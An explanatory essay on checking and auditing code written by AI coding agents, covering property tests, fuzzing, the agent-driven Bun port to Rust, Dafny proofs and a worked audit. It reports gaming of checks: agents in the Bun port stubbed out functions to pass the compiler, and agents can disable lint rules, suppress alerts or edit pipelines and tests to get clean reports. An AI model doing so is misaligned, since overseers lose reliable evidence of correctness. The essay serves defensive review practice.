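A *property-based test* states something that should hold for every input, and a tool then generates inputs to try to break it. With fast-check, a tool for JavaScript and TypeScript, a test can require that a discounted price is never negative and never higher than the original:

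```ts
fc.assert(fc.property(fc.nat(), fc.boolean(), (cents, isMember) => {
  const price = discountedPrice(cents, isMember);
  return price >= 0 && price <= cents;
}));
```

By default, the tool tries 100 generated orders. If one fails, it looks for a simpler order that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand. A person has to choose the property, and it may be too weak. For example, a function that never gave a discount would pass this test.

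Checking a stronger property can expose a problem in the requirement. For example, the property that a more expensive order never costs less after discounts fails here, because a non-member pays €99.99 for a €99.99 order but €90 for a €100 order. The code does what the shop asked for, so only a person can decide whether the shop wanted this.

Random testing may miss such a case. If the tool picks two prices uniformly at random between €0 and €200, about one pair in 360 breaks the property. Testing 100 pairs would find a failure about a quarter of the time, and testing 2,000 would almost always find one.

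*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make more inputs, which takes it further into the program than random text would. The method scales easily because nobody has to work out the right output for each input, but for the same reason a fuzzer can't detect wrong output. It could request every invoice in the shop without reporting a fault, because the handler returns other customers' invoices without crashing.

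### Tests written by the agent

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They examined the smaller part of the AIDev dataset.

Much of this rise came from a change in which agents were in the data. All 412 pull requests in January came from Devin, which still included tests in only 34% of its pull requests in July. By then, Codex accounted for about 69% of all pull requests. Codex had also started to include tests much more often, in 58% of its pull requests in July compared with 31% in May.

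Haque and colleagues recognised test files by their names and did not measure the tests' coverage or whether they could catch faults. A pull request that weakened an existing test would count in the 52%.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a later study, compares 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Those with detectable agent involvement added tests more often than those without, but modified and deleted tests less often. This gives some reassurance that agents don't commonly remove tests to get a passing result, though according to the study, the relationship between agents and test quality is still uncertain.

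The main weakness of an agent's own tests is that they can share its misunderstanding. An agent that puts invoices due today in the shop's overdue list may also write a test that expects them there. The test passes, coverage is complete, and the tests may catch every fault inserted by mutation testing, because they precisely describe the wrong behaviour. An agent can also run its code and copy the output into a test as the expected answer, but that test only checks that the code still produces the same output.

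Such tests still help detect later changes, but they are weak evidence that the original code was right. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) distinguishes a project's existing tests from those the agent wrote alongside its change. Existing tests can show that the agent's code is wrong, provided that the agent can't edit them.

### Porting half a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language with manual memory management, and it often had bugs caused by freeing memory too early, twice or never. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used up to 64 agents at a time to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

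The change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 eight-hour days, one person would have had to read about 190 lines a minute. Sumner relied on these checks instead:

- **The compiler.** Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
- **The existing tests.** On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions of Bun. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite passed on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.
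- **Reviews.** Two AI reviewers examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Sumner checked that they were catching differences between the old code and the new, and read a lot of the code himself.

The compiler was the easiest check to pass with code that didn't work. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with *stubs*, empty stand-ins that compile but don't do what the original functions were meant to do. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

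The reviews also caught faults in code that had compiled. In one case, the code passed memory to a C library that would need it slightly later, but Rust freed the memory immediately, which could have crashed the program or corrupted its data. Rust's compiler couldn't detect this because it has no information about how long a C library will keep using the memory.

### Faults that surfaced later

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, features that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port, and had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, which is impressive, though it counts only faults that somebody noticed. Sumner gives these examples:

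| Difference between the versions | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Zig always ran the code inside an assertion, but Rust removed it from release builds | A necessary function call disappeared, which broke live reloading in some React projects |
| An agent left a placeholder value of 64 where Zig had used 2,048 | The limit on stored long filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached it |
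| Zig ignored a stray byte at the end of some text, but Rust treated it as an error | Reading the text crashed Bun |
| Zig processed colour markers before inserting a package name, but Rust did so afterwards | Bun displayed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` |

All of this code compiled, since none of it broke Rust's rules. The fault in the assertion didn't occur in debug builds, and only a test with a very large project would reveal the limit on filenames. Such faults are also hard to find by reading the code, because the Rust looks almost the same as the Zig.

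The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one index error that the agents had copied. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of the list without warning. The Rust version stopped with an error because Rust checks that an index is within the list while the program runs.

Rust's guarantees also don't cover the whole port. About 4% of the code is in `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler checks less. Faults there can affect code outside the blocks. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a report that one function marked as safe could leave a reference to memory no longer in use.

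Bun's team now runs part of the code under Miri, a tool that detects such errors as a program runs. But according to the Rust project, Miri cannot show that code is sound, because it only examines the runs it is given.

After the merge, the team added coverage-guided fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers. The fuzzer has run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. The code therefore still had faults after passing more than a million checks, although some may have been in the Zig version too.

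Anthropic has used the port in Claude Code since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The stable release, Bun 1.4, followed in August. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for several regressions in 1.4, including web requests that ended before their time limit. The regressions may not have come from the port, because 1.4 also included rewritten HTTP modules and many new features.

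### Why a port is a favourable case

In a port, anyone unsure what the new version should do with some input can run the old program and compare. The agents porting Bun also only had to pass existing tests, which its developers had built up over about five years.

The case shows that agents can satisfy a demanding set of checks, but a team that wants to repeat it needs the checks first. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists a very robust test suite among the requirements, along with a motivated engineer who knows the codebase well. Paul Dix, a software engineer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that people underrate the port when they dismiss it because it had an oracle. He thinks AI can produce highly complex software for anyone who can build a verification system and give proper direction. That may be true, but for a new program, building the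 verification system is a large part of the work.

Some projects can check their code with tests written for another program. Bun is meant to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, so its developers run thousands of Node's tests on every commit. They added 1,517 of these tests for Bun 1.4.

New features usually have nothing comparable to check against. Depending on the agent, 33% to 55% of the pull requests that Haque and colleagues studied were meant to add a feature. No older version of the shop can show whether an invoice due today belongs in the overdue list.

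### What a formal proof consists of

A compiler like Rust's guarantees the same general properties for every program. In Wynter's study, it caught most of the planted defects that any free tool found, but it can't check whether a particular function returns what it should. A *formal proof* can also show that the function does. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into the program itself, a *specification* of what it must do, and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification.

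Here is a function in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, that finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
{
  result := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= result
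  {
    if nums[i] > result { result := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines are the specification. If the list isn't empty, the result must be in the list and no number in the list may be larger. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof. An *invariant* is a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny then checks three steps:

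1. The invariants are true before the loop starts, when `result` is the first number.
2. If they are true before a pass, they are still true after it.
3. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list. The last invariant then covers every number, so the specification follows.

Dafny turns these steps into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. Dafny also checks that the loop ends. If all the checks succeed, the function is correct for every non-empty list, including lists that nobody would think to test. This assumes that Dafny, Z3 and the tools that turn the code into a running program are correct.

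Each line of the specification matters. Without `result in nums`, a function that returned the maximum plus one would also pass.

### How well models write verified code

Models do best when people have already written the program and the specification. In *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to supply only the missing parts of the proofs in DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs. With the researchers' tool, the model produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs, 16 percentage points more than without it. The tool rejects any answer that alters the program's logic, since a model could otherwise make the proof easier by changing what it has to prove.

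Models succeed less often when they must write both the program and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 problems that give the model only the specification. When the benchmark came out, the reported pass rate for Lean, the hardest of its three proof languages, was 27%.

Results are lower still when models have to write all three parts. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, VCG, on 687 Rust programming problems. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. The previous best published result was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, while Opus 4.7 alone scored 1.9% with one attempt per problem. VCG could repair its work and had ten attempts per problem, so the scores are not directly comparable.

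The three kinds of test used different models, languages and problems, so the drop from 86% to 7.8% is not an exact comparison. Newer models may also do much better than Sonnet 3.5. But even good results on these benchmarks would be weak evidence about large applications. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that programs in two earlier Dafny benchmarks average only 19 lines. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a more ambitious process that turns a description of an algorithm into a verified program, but people still supervise it.

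### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A model can get a program past Dafny by proving very little about it. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced Li and colleagues' earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and checked what its proofs covered. A *postcondition* is a statement about the result, such as the `ensures` lines above.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
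| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition used a definition from a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny proved basic properties of these programs, such as that they finish, but not that they give the right answer. The 99.1% verification rate therefore doesn't mean that 99.1% of the programs are correct. The model was following the system's example, which had no postcondition, so the omission doesn't show that it was cheating or unable to write one. The last row is a strict measure, because a postcondition can be meaningful without using a separate definition.

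VCG rejects programs whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification, but the specification itself can still be wrong. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from faulty tests or tools, but a specification that doesn't match the task could also make a verified program fail.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the function returns 0, which satisfies the specification, so the proof is valid. A better proof checker would not catch the error.

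One remedy is to test the specification. Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on answers known to be right or wrong. A postcondition that accepts 0 as the largest number in that list is too weak. This checks a specification roughly the way mutation testing checks a test suite, but somebody has to supply the right and wrong answers.

With a proof, people can read the specification instead of the code, and the specification is often much shorter. For `Max`, they can read three lines and trust Dafny to check the code against them. But a specification for the shop's invoice handler would have to include the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. If its author forgot that rule, Dafny could prove the faulty handler correct.

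## What would an audit of agent-written code need to cover?

An *audit* is a documented judgement, by someone independent of the author, on whether code meets stated criteria. The auditor also records what they did not examine. A passing check is much narrower. An empty ESLint report means only that the enabled rules raised no alerts or that suppressions hid them. An agent can therefore get the same empty report by turning off a rule as by writing sound code.

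Much of an audit's evidence still comes from passing checks. The auditor has to decide how far to trust those checks for a particular change and use other methods to examine what they can't cover. The table lists what an audit would need to cover.

| Subject | Failure it guards against | A working check |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Nobody can reconstruct how a faulty line arose | A record of the agent, model and session behind each change |
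| Changes to the checks | The report is clean because a rule is off | Settings the agent can't edit, and a list of new suppressions |
| Removed behaviour | The agent deletes a feature or safeguard | The old tests, run on the new code |
| Project rules | The code breaks a rule that no public tool contains | Custom lint rules |
| New dependencies | The agent installs an invented or hostile package | Locked versions and an approved list |
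| Permissions and data access | One customer can open another's invoice | A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's records |
| Behaviour | The code compiles but does the wrong thing | Tests whose expected results come from somebody other than the agent |
| Independence | Author and reviewer share a misunderstanding | A reviewer who neither wrote the code nor instructed the agent |
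| Monitoring | The fault appears only in real use | Gradual release, with alarms |
| Responsibility | Everybody assumes that somebody else checked | A named person who answers for the release |

### Recording which agent wrote what

The simplest *provenance record* is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message:

```
Add refunds for cancelled orders

Agent: claude-code
Spec: refunds
```

*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes students who used trailers of this form, with `Agent: none` for work they did themselves. A commit with no trailer is ambiguous, because an agent may have written it without anyone declaring it.

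Most of a project can be agent-written code that isn't labeled as such. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical proof in a repository of 2,778 commits, all generated by language models. Only 788 of the commits (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. An auditor who selected agent-written commits by their labels would have missed the other 1,990.

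A tool can keep more detailed records while the agent works. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format that labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The format can also record which model was used and a link to the conversation. To look up a line, the auditor uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, opens that commit's record and finds the range that contains the line.

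The format doesn't specify where to store the records or what happens to them when developers rewrite the project's history. It also has no field for a signature, so somebody could alter a record unnoticed unless the team protects it in another way. The open-source tool agentdiff signs its records, which can show that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

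Agent Trace is still at an early stage. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed it in the "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams. Where no record exists, researchers can sometimes infer which agent was involved. According to *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), commit message style is a better clue than the code itself. Such an inference is a guess, but it may help an auditor decide where to look.

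Labelling code as AI-generated can improve review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise generated code. When researchers told them that code was generated, they checked it more and repaired it better. The same work warns that a label can become a substitute for testing. An audit should also cover unlabelled lines, since people had introduced most of the leaked credentials that Sakib and colleagues found in agents' pull requests.

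### Protecting the checks

An agent that can edit the linter's configuration can get a clean report without fixing anything. On GitHub, an ordinary pull-request check runs the pull request's version of the pipeline file, so an agent could also delete a step and still get a pass. A team can keep these files where the agent can't edit them, or require a named owner to approve every change to them.

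Suppression comments need a different check because the agent writes them in the code itself. ESLint can ignore them:

```
npx eslint .
npx eslint . --no-inline-config
```

If an alert appears only in the second run, a comment hides it in the first. If the team does the same on the main branch and compares the results, it gets a list of the alerts that this change suppressed. The comparison misses rules that the configuration turns off and values that the agent has declared as `any`, so the auditor has to look for those separately.

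Suppressions also go out of date, as Hu and colleagues found. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a 2025 draft by Booth, Ogata and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations periodically re-evaluate every approved exception to their security requirements.

Existing tests need protection too, and an audit could raise an alert whenever one is modified or deleted. According to *Testing with Coding Agents*, pull requests with agent involvement modify or delete tests less often than other pull requests, so these alerts should interrupt agents' work less often than people's.

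These protections use ordinary features of existing tools, but there is little evidence on how much they improve agents' work.

### What the change removes, and the project's rules

An auditor can look for removed behaviour by running the tests from before the change on the new code. If the agent deleted a tested feature, its test fails. For features without tests, a script can compare the web addresses and exported functions before and after the change. Wynter found that even a check for missing files helps. None of these methods reliably finds a deleted safeguard inside a function, so somebody should read the deleted lines wherever a fault would be serious.

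Project rules must be written down before anyone can audit code against them. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, put their rules in a file called `AGENTS.md`, which they versioned with the code. Scripts check some of the rules before each commit, and a server should repeat those checks because users can skip the scripts.

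### New packages and access to data

A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package a project uses, along with a fingerprint of its contents. The command `npm ci` installs only those versions and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of packages. Any new package therefore appears as a change to the lockfile. A lockfile records malicious packages the same way it records safe ones, so somebody still has to approve each addition. Booth and colleagues also advise watching for changes in a library's ownership.

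A *signed build record* links a finished package to the source code and the build that produced it. Both npm and PyPI accept these records, which help an auditor detect a package that doesn't match its public source. However, an attacker can still publish a correctly signed package.

To check data access, an automated test can log in as one customer and request another customer's records at every address the application offers. In the shop, each request should return "not found". The test should get its list of addresses from the running application, because a list that the agent maintains may leave out the new handler. This test would have caught the faulty invoice handler without any rule about how an ownership check should look.

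An audit should also cover the agent's own permissions. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found coding agents in the automated workflows of more than 6,000 of about 196,000 GitHub repositories. These agents review changes, sort issue reports and modify code, and projects declare different limits for them. An auditor should check whether an agent that only needs to comment on code can also change it or read passwords.

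### Evidence from running the code

The presence of tests is a poor guide to how well they check the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* follows an earlier study of 9,704 pull requests by the same researchers, which found tests in 42.9% of the agent-supported pull requests and 40.0% of the human ones. But *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits added *mocks*, stand-ins that replace a real component during a test, compared with 26% of other test commits. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%.

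Mocks are often sensible, since a test shouldn't charge a real credit card. But if a mock of `saveOrder` always succeeds, the checkout test passes even though the code never waits for the database. An auditor should ask for at least one test of each important path that uses the real database, and can use a mutation score to judge the other tests.

Some faults appear only after release. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. The study reports that AI-generated code had nearly twice as many critical faults in production as peer-reviewed human code. The comparison favours the human code because it had been reviewed, while most teams said they often shipped AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

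A gradual release limits the damage from a fault. The shop could turn on the refund feature for 5% of its customers at first and turn it off if errors rise. It has to wait long enough to catch rare faults, however. If a fault affects one refund in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Many wrong results raise no error, so the shop should also compare the refunds with the original payments every day.

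### Who reviews, and who answers for the result

The person who instructed the agent cannot audit the code independently, because a mistake in their instructions can lead them to accept the wrong code. An independent auditor should work out the expected results from the original request before reading the agent's explanation.

Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory work on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. They follow a nuclear-industry quality standard. Their rules require an independent human reviewer and forbid substituting an AI system. They also require a record of the AI's involvement in each commit, a session log and a fully accountable human author. Code that adds volume without improving the program counts as a defect.

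They tried the rules on two new test cases that coding agents developed. This is the closest of these examples to a full audit, but the trial was small and was run by the people who wrote the rules. The task also suited an audit, because they could compare the results with published experimental measurements.

Companies are less clear about who is responsible. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, respondents considered a change that one agent wrote, another reviewed and an automated system merged. 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable for its behaviour after release, and 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, holds the developer who submits the code responsible. Any of these choices can work if the team makes it before the release and the person chosen has the authority to stop the release.

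### What a sample can show

No auditor can read everything, so part of the audit usually rests on a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of functions is faulty and the reader spots a share *d* of the faulty functions in the sample. The chance of finding nothing in *n* functions is

(1 − p × d)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

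p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

| Functions read, no faults found | Reader spots every fault | Reader spots half | Reader spots a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The last column matters for AI reviewers because the best ones found about a third of the known faults in independent tests. A team can estimate what share of faults its own reader finds by planting known faults in the sample, though these may be easier to find than real ones.

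The formula applies only to a random sample, not to files the auditor picks because they look interesting or files the agent suggests. Finding one fault in 300 functions raises the first bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

Sampling is a poor way to look for a rare fault with serious consequences. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, an upper bound of 1% on the fault rate still allows 100 faulty functions, and one of them could expose every customer's invoices. An auditor should read all the code where a fault would do the most harm, and sample the rest.

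### Auditing a change of 4,000 lines

Suppose an agent adds refunds to the shop and changes 4,000 lines. The auditor first sorts the files by how much harm a fault could do. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that he would send changes to payments, authorisation, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the code.

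| Part of the change | Lines | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refund handlers, permission checks, payments and database changes | 700 | Read in full |
| Lint settings, pipeline, existing tests and package lists | 150 | Read in full |
| Deleted code | 150 | Read in full |
| Other application code, 120 functions | 1,800 | Read 40 functions at random |
| New tests | 700 | Machine-check with mutation testing |
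| Generated client code | 500 | Generate it again and compare |

If the functions average 15 lines, the auditor reads 1,600 lines, or 40% of the change. At an assumed pace of 300 lines an hour, the reading takes five hours and 20 minutes. Writing the expected results, running the tools and documenting the work might bring the total to eight hours.

The linter, type checker, security analyser and old tests run on the whole change. The auditor also writes a few tests from the shop's refund policy before reading the code. If the agent misunderstood the policy, its own tests may repeat the mistake, and the auditor's tests may catch it.

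In this example, the full reading reveals a handler that refunds an order without checking whose order it is. The comparison of lint runs shows three new suppressions, one of which hides a missing `await`. The agent repairs both faults, and the auditor reads the repairs and reruns the checks.

The auditor finds no faults in the 40 sampled functions. Because the sample is a third of a small group, the bound is somewhat tighter than the formula above gives. With 95% confidence, at most 7 of the 120 functions are faulty if the auditor spots every fault, or at most 15 if the auditor spots half. That is a weak result for reading 600 lines, and it is acceptable here only because a fault in this code could cause a nuisance but not a theft. If the auditor had found a serious fault in the sample, they would have read the other 80 functions, which would have taken another four hours.

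The closing statement could look like this:

> I, M. Okafor, audited the refund feature at the final commit of its pull request, which changed 4,000 lines. A coding agent wrote the code, and the session log is in the repository. I checked the code against the shop's refund policy, access rules and architecture rules. I read 1,000 lines in full and 40 of the 120 other functions, chosen at random. Only tools checked the new tests and generated code. I found a missing ownership check and a missing `await`, and I have checked both repairs. I found no faults in the 40 sampled functions, which is compatible with up to 7 faulty functions among the 120, or up to 15 if I notice only half of all faults. I did not examine behaviour under heavy load, the payment provider's software or the source code of one new package. I judge the feature fit for release to 5% of customers, and I recommend extending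 the release after 3,000 refunds if they match the payments. Any further change to refund permissions needs a new audit. J. Lind is responsible for the release.

A reader who disagrees with the judgement can see which part to challenge. A green tick on the same pull request would not have shown that the package and the 80 functions had not been read.

### What the law and the main US framework require

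The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. The requirements are technology-neutral, and the manufacturer's duties don't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include several parts of the audit above:

- The manufacturer must assess and document the product's security risks.
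- It must exercise due diligence over components from third parties.
- It must keep a machine-readable list of components that covers at least the top-level dependencies.
- It must test and review the product's security regularly.
- It must declare, under its sole responsibility, that the product complies.

The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must give an early warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Provenance records and component lists would help a team find the affected code in time to meet these deadlines.

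The Act probably wouldn't cover the shop's website alone, because it excludes websites that don't support a product's functions. If the shop also offers an app that customers install, the Act would probably cover the app and the shop's own server software that the app needs.

Packages that an agent installs are clearly third-party components. Code that it writes directly into the project looks more like the manufacturer's own, but the text of the EU Cyber Resilience Act doesn't settle this explicitly. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026.

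NIST's framework is guidance, not law. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still lists version 1.1 as the final version, and the public comment period for the 1.2 draft closed in January 2026. The draft's review practices apply to *human-readable code*, which includes all source code, so they cover agent-written code without mentioning it. NIST's supplement on AI covers the development of AI models, not the code those models write.

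The draft is less strict about independence than the rules at Idaho. For a design review, Booth and colleagues accept review by qualified people who were not involved in the design, by automated processes, or by both. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* argues that the framework assumes human developers and should require independent automated verification. Sonar sells such verification, but its point about the assumption is fair. A team that had not decided to treat the agent as a separate risk could follow the draft's wording closely and still let the agent edit its own checks.

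### Does the audit cost more than the agent saves?

The audit in the example takes a full working day, which is more fairly compared with the time the whole team saves than with the hour an agent may have spent writing the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers changed roughly 350 lines per active day in early 2025 and 820 in April 2026, when AI wrote most of the code. Changing 4,000 lines would take 11.4 days at the earlier rate and 4.9 days at the later one. The difference is about 52 working hours, and an eight-hour audit would use up 15% of it. Somebody would have had to review a human-written version as well, so the audit adds less than eight hours of extra work.

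This calculation assumes that the shop needed all 4,000 lines. If a person could have built the same feature in 2,000, it would have taken 5.7 days at the earlier rate, and the agent saves only about seven hours. The audit then takes longer than the time the agent saved. The objection is right about bloated code, and a team has good reason to reject such code before auditing it.

The objection also holds for small changes. A developer who opens 44 pull requests a month can't get eight hours of auditing for each. Gill told Kerner that most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review, and that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. The company has an interest in showing that AI review works, but research by He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of reverted changes when there was less human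 review.

The protections for lint settings, suppressions, tests and packages take little human time once set up, so they can run on every change. A team can then save the full audit for code that handles money, permissions or private data, and read a random sample of everything else each month.

Skipping these checks creates work later. In the New Relic study, engineers who keep services running reported losing up to a third of their week to sorting out and reworking AI-generated code that had reached users unchecked. A third of a 40-hour week is about 13 hours, more time than the audit of the refund feature, though this is an upper figure from a vendor's survey.
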